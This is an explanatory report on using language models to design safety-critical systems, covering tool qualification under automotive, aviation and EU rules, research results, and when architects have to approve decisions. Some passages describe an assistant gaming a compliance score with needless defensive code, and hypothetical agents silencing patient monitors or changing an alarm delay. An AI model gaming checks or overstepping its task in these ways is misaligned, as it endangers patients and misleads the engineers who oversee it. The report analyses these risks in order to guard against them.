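Suppose a car maker has a language model write the architecture for a braking system. The model can introduce an error, such as the missing link between the brakes and the central controller that one of Shah and colleagues' interviewees described, so its impact is TI2. The qualification it needs then depends on how likely the engineers are to detect such an error. If they work out the necessary links from the requirements themselves and compare them with the design, they may be able to argue for TD1, in which case the model needs no qualification. If the design goes straight to the programmers, the rating is TD3 and the strictest level applies.

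A single rating for the whole model would be too coarse, because a check that catches one kind of mistake may miss another. Reactive Systems listed the possible malfunctions of Reactis and rated each one. For most uses, at least one malfunction had a detection rating of TD3, so the company generally classifies the tool as TCL3. The same exercise for the braking system might look like this.

| Possible error in the design | Later check | Detection | Level |
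|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes have no link to the controller | Engineers compare the design with their own list of links | TD1 | TCL1 |
| A warning reaches the driver too late | The team times a prototype under typical conditions | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Two backup controllers share one power supply | A second copy of the same model reads the design | TD3 | TCL3 |

The ratings are illustrative, but they show where a team should put its effort. The shared power supply puts the model at TCL3. The team could write a checking program instead of trying to qualify the model. The program would trace every controller to its power supply and fail the design if two backups share one. This would improve the detection rating without changing the model.

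These definitions of "high" and "medium" confidence include no numbers, so a company that wants to avoid the cost of qualification has a reason to rate its reviewers generously. Since people often approve flawed plans that look plausible, "an architect will read it" shouldn't be enough for TD1. The company would need to show what the architect checks, and preferably how often she finds planted faults.

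Railway engineers classify tools in a similar way. *Making ProB compatible with SWI-Prolog* (2022) quotes two classes from the European rail standard EN 50128. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss a defect but can't put one into the software. A T3 tool's output contributes directly or indirectly to the software that runs. A model that reviews architectures would probably belong in T2, while one that writes them would belong in T3, because programmers base the code on the design.

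### Aircraft software: verify the output or qualify the tool

Aircraft makers follow DO-178C, which divides software into five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for software that could cause a catastrophe, and Level E has no objectives. Section 12.2 of DO-178C explains when a tool needs qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify it. *AC 20-115D*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its counterpart from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, both direct companies to section 12.2.

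Under DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step and doesn't verify the tool's output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains this rule and lists architecture among the outputs a tool might produce. If the company verifies a generated architecture independently of the tool, it doesn't need to qualify the tool. The Forum is a user group for DO-178C and related documents, and its paper isn't official guidance, but EASA has since taken the same position on AI tools.

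The Forum gives the example of a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. Aerospace projects usually don't qualify their compilers because thorough testing of the finished software also tests the compiler's output. An architecture is harder to check this way. If two backup systems share a power supply, every test may pass unless someone thinks to cut the power during a test.

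When a tool does need qualification, the effort depends on its role. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) describes three criteria from section 12.2.2 that are used to assign a tool one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs). The table applies the criteria to a model used on Level A software.

| What the model does | Level required |
|---|---|
| Writes the architecture, and the company verifies it fully and independently | None |
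| Writes the architecture, and nobody verifies it | TQL-1 |
| Checks the architecture, and the company drops a further check because of the result | TQL-4 |
| Checks the architecture, and replaces only that check | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. Pothon explains the step from TQL-5 to TQL-4 by saying that DO-178C relies on a series of filters to catch errors. A company that drops a later check because an earlier tool found nothing has removed a filter, so it needs stronger evidence that the tool is reliable.

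A language model that writes architectures is unlikely to reach TQL-1. Even TQL-4 requires a description of every function the tool has, which nobody could write for a general-purpose model. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) concludes that models that write code, a similar case, would need the strictest category of qualification, and that the company would have to repeat the slow and expensive process for each new version. Since AI companies release models every few months, a model could be obsolete before anyone had finished qualifying it.

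A model looks easier to qualify as a checker because, at TQL-5, a company doesn't have to provide evidence of how the tool was developed, which suits a model whose training is secret. But qualification is also meant to establish that a tool works consistently and reliably, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) notes. A model that changes its verdict from one run to the next would have trouble meeting that standard.

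For now, the practical choice is to verify what the model writes. The verifier doesn't always have to be human. The Forum's condition is that verification must be independent of the tool, and DO-330 has a question-and-answer entry on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. A company could qualify a small program that checks conformance rules and use it to verify part of a generated architecture. It would still need people, or other qualified tools, to verify everything the rules don't cover.

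DO-178C also requires some checks to be independent whether or not a tool is involved. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C as an assurance case. Its argument begins to include the adequacy of the architecture at Level C. At Level B, some checks on test coverage must be independent, as must ten checks on requirements, algorithms, code and configuration data, but none of the ten is on architecture. Level A, where a failure could do more harm, requires more independent checks.

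Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C seldom explains why its objectives are sufficient. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed on the objectives but not on the reasons for them. A safety standard's requirement for approval is therefore weak evidence that the approval prevents accidents. Four common arguments for approval need to be tested separately.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

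Some failures have to be so rare that nobody could observe enough operation to rule them out. In EASA's proposed rules for AI in aviation, "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. If failures happen at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is:

e^(−*λt*)

A system that fails on average once in a billion hours has a 5% chance of running for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Engineers would therefore need to run a thousand copies day and night for 340 years without a failure before they could be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than one failure in a billion hours.

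A hospital might accept a less demanding target for its alarm service, such as losing no more than one critical alarm in 100,000. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 300,000 alarms without a loss. The hospital could reach that number by replaying recorded signals, but only if the recordings resemble the conditions that matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that the quality of operational evidence limits what engineers can claim from it. A recording of 300,000 alarms from ordinary nights is poor evidence of how the service would behave when a network fault makes every monitor on six wards reconnect at once.

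Testing therefore has to be combined with an argument about what can fail in the design, what happens next, and which part of the system limits the damage. This is a good reason to scrutinise an architecture before anyone builds it, but not a reason to require a person's approval in particular. An architect can't detect a one-in-a-billion failure by reading diagrams, and her approval adds no hours of testing. A mathematical proof that the service never discards a critical alarm would be much stronger evidence, whoever or whatever wrote it, if an independent program had checked the proof and the model of the service was accurate.

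### One mistake that defeats every safeguard

Engineers often achieve low failure rates by combining safeguards. Suppose that the alarm service's alert to the nurse's phone fails once in 1,000 alarms, and the alert to the nursing station fails equally often. If the two failures are unrelated, both alerts fail once in a million alarms:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

But both alerts pass through the central router. If the router itself fails once in 10,000 alarms, then the chance that neither alert arrives is roughly:

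1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/9,900

The shared router makes the service about a hundred times less reliable than the first calculation suggested, so the hospital's architecture decision record requires every monitor to keep sounding in the room. Suppose an agent, asked to reduce noise at night, silences the monitor as soon as the router accepts the alarm. Every component still works and the patients sleep better, but if the router fails just after accepting an alarm, no alert remains.

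A reviewer that shares the designer's blind spots can miss the designer's mistakes. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant at the car supplier AUMOVIO whose developers keep the checker independent of the generator for this reason. They would do the same if they extended the assistant to writing tests.

That kind of independence doesn't require a person. Railway companies use ProB, a verification tool written in the programming language Prolog. Its developers want to run it on two separate Prolog implementations and accept a result only if both agree. This would catch a fault in either implementation, but a mistake in ProB's own code could produce the same wrong answer twice.

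A human architect is useful as a second reviewer because she knows some things that are not in any model's training data. She may know, for example, that the router and its standby are plugged into the same socket. But a program that traces every path from monitor to nurse would be more reliable than she is at finding dependencies that appear in the design, such as the shared router. The danger of a shared mistake is therefore a reason to use a different kind of reviewer, human or not.

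### Requirements that are wrong or missing

DO-178C's testing rules are very thorough, but the tests can only be as good as the requirements. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (Zaeske, Albini and colleagues, 2024) describes the test coverage measure required for Level A software as perhaps the strictest in safety-critical software. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the alarm service alerts the nursing station when an alarm is critical and nobody has responded, three tests are enough to show this for both conditions.

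| Is the alarm critical? | Has nobody responded? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Alert the station |
| No | Yes | No alert |
| Yes | No | No alert |

Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that both conditions matter. But every test must trace to a requirement, and no requirement describes a colleague holding the nurse's phone. So no test checks for that case, and the service could achieve full coverage with the fingerprint lock in place.

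Holloway and Graydon explain that a company that follows DO-178C may correctly implement bad requirements if the requirements for the whole system fail to account for a known hazard. Aviation deals with this problem outside DO-178C. They write that the document relies on sound system requirements and on a separate safety process that identifies hazards and assigns the software its level. They add that DO-178C alone would not serve industries where software developers usually write their own requirements.

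This warning applies to tools that generate architectures. MAAD's agents extract the requirements, reconcile conflicts between them, and then check the design against the reconciled requirements. If a hospital copied aviation's software checks but let the agents settle the requirements, it would leave out the process that those checks depend on.

Missing requirements are a strong reason to involve the people who will use the system, but they don't make an architect's approval essential. A nurse who tries a mock-up for ten minutes may find a problem in a design that three architects have approved. Sign-off is also late to discover such a problem, because the team has already based a design on the wrong requirements.

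### Somebody to answer for the decision

Accountability is the only argument for human approval that requires a person by definition, because a tool can't be responsible for anything. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) sets out the agency's principles for AI in aviation. It requires designers to distinguish the responsibilities they assign to human beings from the requirements they assign to systems and tools, as quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

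Naming a responsible person makes a design safer only if it changes what that person does. Someone who knows she must defend the hospital's alarm service to an inquiry may ask about the router's standby copy when she otherwise wouldn't have. If she approves the design only as a matter of routine, the hospital will know whom to blame for an accident but won't have prevented it. Accountability is still worth having, because patients who are harmed deserve an explanation from somebody who can give one.

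Who may approve a design varies by field. Qualified engineers have to review everything AUMOVIO's assistant produces, and the assistant doesn't automate compliance work. Manufacturers of health software in England rely on their clinical safety officers. In aviation, the authorities also take part in approval. Holloway and Graydon note that the FAA has long approved software only as part of a specific product, so an aircraft maker couldn't treat an architecture accepted in one aircraft as approved for another.

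The person who approves a design needs more than a summary. *Generation and Verification* describes how its assistant could raise its score by adding defensive code everywhere. This would not make the code safer, and the extra branches could slow it down, which matters in a system with strict deadlines. An approver who saw only the score would be misled. The developers recommend keeping the prompts, the model's identity and the checkers' reports, which would let an approver find out what the score left out.

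Accountability is also different from liability for damages. A company or its insurer can compensate an injured patient even if no individual approved the design. Liability gives the company a financial reason to prevent accidents, but it doesn't ensure that anyone understood the alarm service before the hospital switched it on.

### Where regulators stand

EASA has taken the clearest position on AI design tools. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If a company relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This applies the reasoning of DO-178C to AI, and it readily covers a language model that writes architectures. EASA also warned that placing a human "in the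 loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. It wants that person to have a workable role with training, clear responsibility and the ability to override the system. EASA was writing mainly about people who operate AI systems, but an architect who approves generated designs needs the same things.

The paper describes EASA's approach but isn't binding, and the rules are still incomplete. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that EASA will extend them to generative AI later. According to 120magl, a site about drone rules, the specifications also exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI verification tools that work without independent human checks. A company therefore would not be able to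 replace its human reviewers with a model under these specifications.

Alongside the proposal, EASA is working on AI-based tools, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists as a separate part of the agency's programme for 2024 to 2027. In June 2026 the agency also published a draft concept paper on more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present, and took comments until August (EASA, 2026). The draft covers AI that helps operate aircraft and other systems, not AI that helps design them.

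Manufacturers in the United States have less guidance. JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* (2026), an article by an aviation consultancy, states that no FAA rule or circular covers the use of AI to design aircraft. The firm expects the FAA to hold generated designs to the existing safety requirements and not to accept those designs as a substitute for engineering judgment. This is the firm's own prediction, but it is consistent with the FAA's roadmap. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) is of little help to manufacturers because it applied only to the agency's own staff and contractors, and it expired in March 2026.

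The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has made it easier for manufacturers to use AI in some of their work. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends checking production and quality management software, explicitly including AI tools, only as much as the risk requires. A company that makes infusion pumps could apply it to a model that sorts factory defect reports. But the guidance doesn't cover the verification and validation of a device's own software, for which the FDA refers manufacturers to an older document, so the company can't use it to justify a lighter check of the pump's architecture. In August 2026 the FDA also asked for comments on how to keep AI-enabled devices safe and effective, as MedTech Dive reports, but that request concerns AI inside a device rather than AI used to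 design one.

NASA is more restrictive. Its software assurance guidance recommends that projects limit AI to uses that aren't safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. Under this guidance, a project would need that approval before using a model to design a safety-critical system.

More specific standards are being developed. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (June 2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also list an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for publication at the end of 2026. Until such standards take effect, companies have to apply rules that committees wrote for more predictable tools.

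### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, though people sometimes cite it as a general rule that a human must approve what an AI produces. Other requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, record-keeping and accuracy. The purpose of Article 14, according to Waller's slides, is to "prevent or minimize risks".

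Whether Article 14 applies to a design tool therefore depends on whether the tool counts as a high-risk AI system, not on how dangerous the system it helps to design is. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to design the alarm service, and the finished service is ordinary code with fixed rules. The service could endanger patients, but it contains no AI to oversee. The language model is an AI system, but it does not help run the ward, and it may fall outside the high-risk category because it is a general tool for writing software.

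The answer could change if the filter used machine learning to decide which alarms were false. It would then be an AI system making decisions about patients' safety, and might well be high-risk. In that case, staff would need a way to oversee the filter while it was running, but an architect still wouldn't need to have approved the decision to include it.

In aviation, the AI Act works through the industry's own rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A company that designs conventional flight software with a language model would therefore look first to DO-178C, which addresses who or what has verified the architecture. A hospital that wants an architect to approve its alarm service may also have to look beyond the Act's Article 14, to health software standards, its contract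 with the supplier or its own policy.

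## How well do language models handle safety-critical design?

Researchers have tested language models on several tasks in safety-critical projects, such as writing code to strict rules, checking the order of events in a design, and listing what could go wrong. The models score well when a program grades their work, and in a study of radiotherapy software they suggested hazards that earlier expert analyses had missed. They are much worse at judging how serious a hazard is, and in car design that judgment determines how strict engineers have to be.

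### Counting broken rules at AUMOVIO

*Generation and Verification* describes a coding assistant whose developers took more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code and kept 822 for testing, 574 in C and 248 in C++. For each function, a model received the name, inputs, documentation, linked requirements and any diagram of the behaviour, and then wrote the body. People had already settled the architecture, so the test measures only how well models implement an existing design.

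The researchers scored the code with checkers that search its text for patterns. The coding rules include checking that a reference to a place in memory isn't empty before using it. The architecture rules cover layers and interfaces. The table gives the average number of violations per function.

| Author of the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
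| Qwen3-32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained further on AUMOVIO's code | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| The same, with near-duplicates removed from the training code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The engineers' C code broke more rules than any model's. Their C++ code broke the fewest coding rules, and only one model did better on the architecture rules.

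The researchers don't conclude that the generated C code is safer. Engineers often leave out a check because another part of the program already guarantees the condition, and a checker that looks at one function at a time counts the omission as a violation. For example, if the alarm service's router never passes on an alarm without a nurse's phone number, the notifier doesn't need to test for a missing number, but the checker would still count the missing test as a violation. A model that tests every condition in every function scores better. Under the C++ rules, scores depend less on such tests and more on following AUMOVIO's own conventions, which its engineers do routinely.

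The models also had an advantage because their instructions contained the scoring rules, with examples of good and bad code. The engineers had written for AUMOVIO's full verification process, and the scoring rules are a simplified part of it.

The explanation about missing checks is plausible, but the researchers based it on inspecting the code and didn't count how many of the checks were unnecessary. Leaving out a check also makes a function depend on the rest of the architecture. If an agent later lets the gateway call the notifier directly, the router's guarantee no longer applies, and nothing in the notifier will catch a missing number.

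The researchers report no compilation or test results, so these scores don't show whether the generated functions work. Newer models have also overtaken all of those tested.

### Who runs the checks

AUMOVIO's assistant has separate tools for writing, editing and checking a function. The agent can run the checker, but a developer can also run it at any time on any code, so checking doesn't depend on the model that wrote the code. People specify the interfaces and requirements, the agent writes or revises the function, and people check and review it before it goes into the product.

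Nine developers tried the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. When asked which tool they used most, they chose the checker four times and each of the others three times. This lead is only one vote, and the researchers kept no record of actual use, yet they emphasize it. Developers also ran the checker on code that people had written, which is more informative than the vote. One of the nine said the generated code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time.

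### From cruise control to event chains

An earlier approach was to have a model rewrite its code until it passed a set of checks. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a small model write adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to produce code that compiled and passed the style checks and unit tests. All three resulting versions followed a simulated car at about ten metres.

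Whether ten metres is safe depends on speed, since a car covers that distance in one second at 36 km/h and in half a second at 72 km/h. Kirchner and Knoll also count it as a success that the car never braked harder than 5 m/s², even in emergencies, although their own requirement exempted emergency braking from this limit. The exemption makes sense because a car travelling at 72 km/h needs 40 metres to stop at 5 m/s².

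Knoll's group at the Technical University of Munich has since done more of the checking before the model writes code. The group uses event chains, which are ordered lists of events from a sensor's signal to the car's response, with the inputs and outputs of each step. In *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems*, Petrovic, Kroth and colleagues (2025) started with a one-sentence request for the hazard lights to come on when a camera or laser sensor detects a pedestrian. The model chose signals from the vehicle's catalogue and drafted an event chain. After a program checked the chain, the model wrote the code, with instructions to use the chosen signals. The code worked on a modified Volkswagen van mounted on a test bench.

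An instruction can't guarantee that a model uses only those signals. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic and Knoll, 2026) describes a firmer limit, in which the model writes only the inside of a component, such as the calculation of how many seconds remain before a collision. An ordinary program then generates the connections between components from the validated event chain. The model therefore can't add a direct link from the camera to the brakes at this stage.

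### Checking the code before deployment

The workflow in Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*, starts from existing code and works back to an event chain:

1. A program reads the vehicle's catalogues of signals and messages, including their names and permitted values.
2. A search tool picks out the entries relevant to the code, because a full catalogue can have thousands.
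3. The language model lists the signals and messages that the code uses. A validator checks that each one exists in the catalogue and has an acceptable format and value.
4. The model draws the code's behaviour as an event chain, and a program converts the drawing into a structured file.
5. A checker compares the file with rules about order, such as "brake after pedestrian detected".
6. If a rule fails, an engineer or the model corrects the code.
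7. The team runs the code that passes in a simulator or on a test bench.

In a parallel process, the language model turns an engineer's description of the planned system's components and connections into a formal model, and a program tests it against conformance rules. In the example, steering commands must stay within 15 degrees either way, the target speed must not exceed 30 km/h, and messages from the central computer to the controller for one zone of the car must travel by Ethernet.

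Petrovic and colleagues tested the code check on three faulty emergency-braking programs. One accelerated towards a pedestrian, one relied on a laser sensor that the car didn't have, and one braked before detecting anybody. With GPT-5, the workflow caught the faults in nine, nine and ten out of ten runs. With Llama 3.3, it caught them in seven, eight and eight. In the October 2026 update, Petrovic and Knoll report success rates of up to 100% for GPT-5 and 80% to 90% for two newer models that a company can run on its own computers.

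Thirty runs on three programs are better evidence of consistency than of the range of faults the workflow can catch. The researchers report no runs on fault-free programs, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Order rules also can't express every safety requirement. A car that detects a pedestrian and then brakes far too gently would pass every order rule in the example.

The checker gives the same answer every time, but it examines a chain that a language model extracted from the code. If the model leaves out a step, the checker is checking the wrong program. The timing checks in the 2025 version have a similar weakness. The hazard lights had to come on within 90 milliseconds, but the checker compared this limit with an estimate in the model's diagram rather than a measurement.

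A system model can also pass formal checks and still describe the wrong system. When Petrovic and Knoll's group asked four language models to write system models directly in a complicated file format, at most 20% of the files were valid. When the language models wrote a simpler format and a program converted it, 100% were valid. But with GPT-4o, only about 93% of the elements had the right meaning.

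Simulation is the last safeguard, and the group has also tried using a language model to generate the simulation tests. GPT-4o reliably wrote the pass criteria for a test, but in ten attempts it never produced a completely correct set-up for a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. It had trouble timing the car and the pedestrian so that their paths met. A badly timed test could let a faulty braking system pass because the pedestrian was never in the way.

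### Rating hazards in cars

All these checks depend on somebody having worked out what the system must prevent. Car makers do this early, in a hazard analysis and risk assessment. For each dangerous situation, engineers rate how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how easily those involved could avoid harm. They then use a fixed table to convert the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, where D is the strictest, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

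Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 such cases from industrial projects, all concerning a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. They scored the safety levels with a measure called F1, averaged over the levels so that rare ones count as much as common ones:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

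GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, at only 0.261 out of 1. A short set of hand-written rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Two engineers who independently reviewed the cases agreed about 90% of the time, so disagreement between experts can't explain the low scores.

The most dangerous mistake is to rate a real hazard as QM, because engineers may then drop the special safety measures it needs. With three solved examples in the prompt, the models did this for 14.9% of the hazards at levels A to C. When Wu and colleagues also asked them to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0%. Yet written reasoning raised the overall accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 24% to 53%, probably because so many of the correct answers are QM. A company that chose its prompt by overall accuracy alone could therefore dismiss more real hazards.

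The models also made overly cautious mistakes, which waste effort but don't leave anyone unprotected. In one case, a car was already slowing down with a pedestrian 33 metres ahead. The experts chose level B because they judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision, while the model chose the stricter level D.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models are much better at describing hazards than at rating them. Most models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.200 out of 1 on whether the chain of causes matched the experts' account. Some of the marking may be too harsh. In the paper's example of an omission, the model doesn't mention that the road runs downhill, but that detail isn't in the scenario as printed either.

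### Radiotherapy and chemical plants

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas used four language models to look for ways that automated radiotherapy planning could go wrong. Experts had already analysed the software twice, and their second analysis listed 290 possible failures. The models suggested 190. The team rejected 44 of these as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

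The team rated each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplied the results:

risk = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

Three of the new failures scored above 125, the threshold for high risk. The worst, with a score of 8 × 5 × 9 = 360, was that staff might skip their own checks because they assumed the software had already done them. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that this could happen, although their clinics had safeguards against it.

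This is good evidence that models can add to an expert analysis, even though ChatGPT-4 and the others are now old. It is also evidence against letting models set priorities. The models' average risk score was 110, and the experts' was 36. The two rankings had an agreement score of 0.53, where random ordering would give 0.5, although Nair and colleagues call this "modest agreement".

The study can't show how many hazards the models would have missed on their own, because the team removed every failure that the experts already knew about. The prompts also came from people who had worked with the software for at least three years, so the models had expert guidance when they produced the new ideas.

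Models working alone on a chemical process did worse. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models a diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments and asked for a standard hazard worksheet. All four worksheets closely resembled an expert's, with similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The suggested safeguards were mostly procedures for staff to follow. These models, which included GPT-4o, are also old, but the result is another reason to distrust similarity scores.

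### Hazards that nobody lists

False hazards are easier to count than missing ones because an expert can identify a bad suggestion but not a danger that nobody has thought of. Siddique argues in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) that no one can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete.

One remedy is to make the search systematic. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe actions by each part of a system that controls something. For the alarm service, the router might fail to send an alert, send it to the wrong nurse, send it too late, or stop too soon. The tool creates a blank for every such combination, and the model must fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. Models from five companies found between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. The blanks prevent omissions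 only for the controllers and actions in the model's own diagram, so if the diagram leaves out a colleague who is holding the nurse's phone, the tool creates no blanks for that colleague's actions.

Siddique's larger concern is that a generated analysis narrows what people look for. An engineer who starts from a draft may spend most of her time checking it, think in its categories, and doubt any hazard it doesn't mention. Suppose that she would find 70% of the hazards alone and the model 50%, and that their omissions are unrelated. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find:

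1 − (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85, or 85%

If reading the model's draft first reduces her own share to 40%, together they find:

1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.70, or 70%

She would have done just as well without the model. Siddique's work is theoretical, and nobody knows how large the effect is in practice. But working separately from the model first is an easy precaution. The radiotherapy study followed a similar order, since the experts finished their analyses years before the models made their suggestions.

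### What a safety claim would still need

A car maker could use all these kinds of evidence to argue that its car brakes in time for pedestrians, but each would leave part of the claim unsupported.

| Measure | What a good result supports | What the claim would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | The code avoids certain known bad patterns | Proof or tests that it meets its requirements, with timings from the car's own hardware |
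| Hazard coverage | The team has considered many dangers | Reasons to think that no serious danger is missing, and a safeguard for each one on the list |
| Simulated behaviour | The design works in the situations tested | Evidence that the simulator matches real roads, and tests with rain, darkness and failed sensors |

The hazard ratings and the functions also have to belong to the same design. AUMOVIO's researchers tested functions without the hazard analysis behind them, and Wu and colleagues tested hazard ratings without a design that depended on them. None of these studies followed a generated architecture from its hazards to a finished product and then counted the product's failures in use.

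For the alarm service, the hospital would have to link every serious hazard to a requirement, a design that meets it, and a test result. If the network could fail just after the router accepts an alarm, the monitor must keep sounding until a nurse responds. The architecture must then give the monitor a way to detect the response, and someone has to disconnect the network during an alarm to check that the sound continues. A model can draft all the documents, but the hospital still needs the test result. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which concerns medical devices, adds that experts should inspect the evidence behind each generated hazard or safeguard before accepting it, and record why they accepted it.

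## How can a team decide which design decisions need an architect?

An architect who has to approve every decision will end up approving most of them without reading them, but if she approves none, an agent may decide by itself where to put the alarm router. The focus group at EuroPLoP proposed matching the oversight to how critical each decision is. Their definition of "critical" works for mistakes that only cost money to undo, but it leaves out how badly a mistake could hurt someone and how soon anyone would notice it.

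Researchers have also designed detailed approval procedures for generated architectures. None of them has yet measured how many bad designs the approvals stop.

### The criticality rule

One participant in the focus group defined criticality as uncertainty combined with the cost of change. Nobody objected, and van Heesch and colleagues call it the "universal criterion" for setting the level of human oversight. The location of the alarm router rates high on both, because the hospital can't be sure how often its network will fail and moving the router later would be expensive. The size of the type on the nurse's phone rates low on both.

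The rule makes sense when a mistake only causes rework, because the quickest way to settle an uncertain decision that is easy to reverse is to try it. It fails when a mistake hurts somebody before the team reverses the decision.

This has happened with medical alerts. The FDA (2025) warned that some people who use glucose monitors, insulin pumps and similar devices had not received or heard alerts on their smartphones. Some of these cases may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths, according to a summary by the American Hospital Association (2025). *Missing Safety Alerts For Smartphone-Compatible Diabetes Devices*, a notice from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, lists causes such as disabled notifications and "do not disturb" mode. Anyone can change these settings in seconds, and their effect is well understood, so the criticality rule would rate them close to zero. The settings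 are on the user's phone, but a designer decides whether the app checks them and warns the patient.

The alarm service has a similar setting, the 20-second wait before an unanswered alarm goes to the nursing station. Suppose an agent that is tidying the settings file changes 20 to 200. Correcting this takes a minute, but until then:

late alarms = unanswered alarms per day × days until someone notices

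If nurses miss ten critical alarms a day on their phones and nobody notices the mistake for 30 days, 300 alarms reach the nursing station three minutes late. A daily test alarm would reveal the mistake within a day and limit the late alarms to about ten. Changing the setting takes the same amount of work in both cases.

The wait isn't an architecture decision under the definition, which covers only decisions that are hard to reverse. But the agent can still change this setting, so the team has to decide who approves the change. The participants also seem to have considered harm, which the definition leaves out. One judged decisions by their "blast radius", and another became more scared the closer a change came to a database with 10 million users.

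The radiotherapy team described in the previous section had the opposite gap, because its risk score multiplied severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection but left out the cost of change. A team could ask how likely a decision is to be wrong, what it would cost to change later, how badly it could hurt someone before then, and how soon anyone would notice. Multiplying the answers would be a mistake, because a cost of change near zero would make the score low even if the decision could severely injure someone. It is safer to involve an architect if a wrong decision would be very expensive to undo, or if it could injure someone before anyone noticed.

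### Where teams already ask for approval

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examines 50 agent loops from a public catalogue. Each loop is a reusable set of instructions that tells a coding agent when to start, what to achieve, how to check the result and when to stop. Human approval appears in 36% of them, mostly before actions that are destructive, affect a live system, involve money or reach people outside the team. Only one loop relies mainly on a person to check the result, while 70% rely mainly on tests or rules that a program can run.

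These loops therefore tend to require human approval before actions with serious consequences and leave routine checking to programs. This is evidence of what their designers consider sensible, not of what works. Macedo was the only person who classified the loops, and the catalogue isn't a random sample. A published loop also doesn't show how often the person rejects an action.

Developers report similar preferences. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 63% require approval or a warning before risky actions, and 65% want the agent to check with them before it changes critical, live or security-sensitive code.

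How much freedom developers give an agent seems to depend more on the developer than on the work. Respondents rated how independently their agents worked on 11 activities, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained only 2%. Some of the remaining variation could come from developers disagreeing about which activities to give agents more freedom on. Two developers at the hospital might therefore treat the same change differently, which is a good reason to write the rule down.

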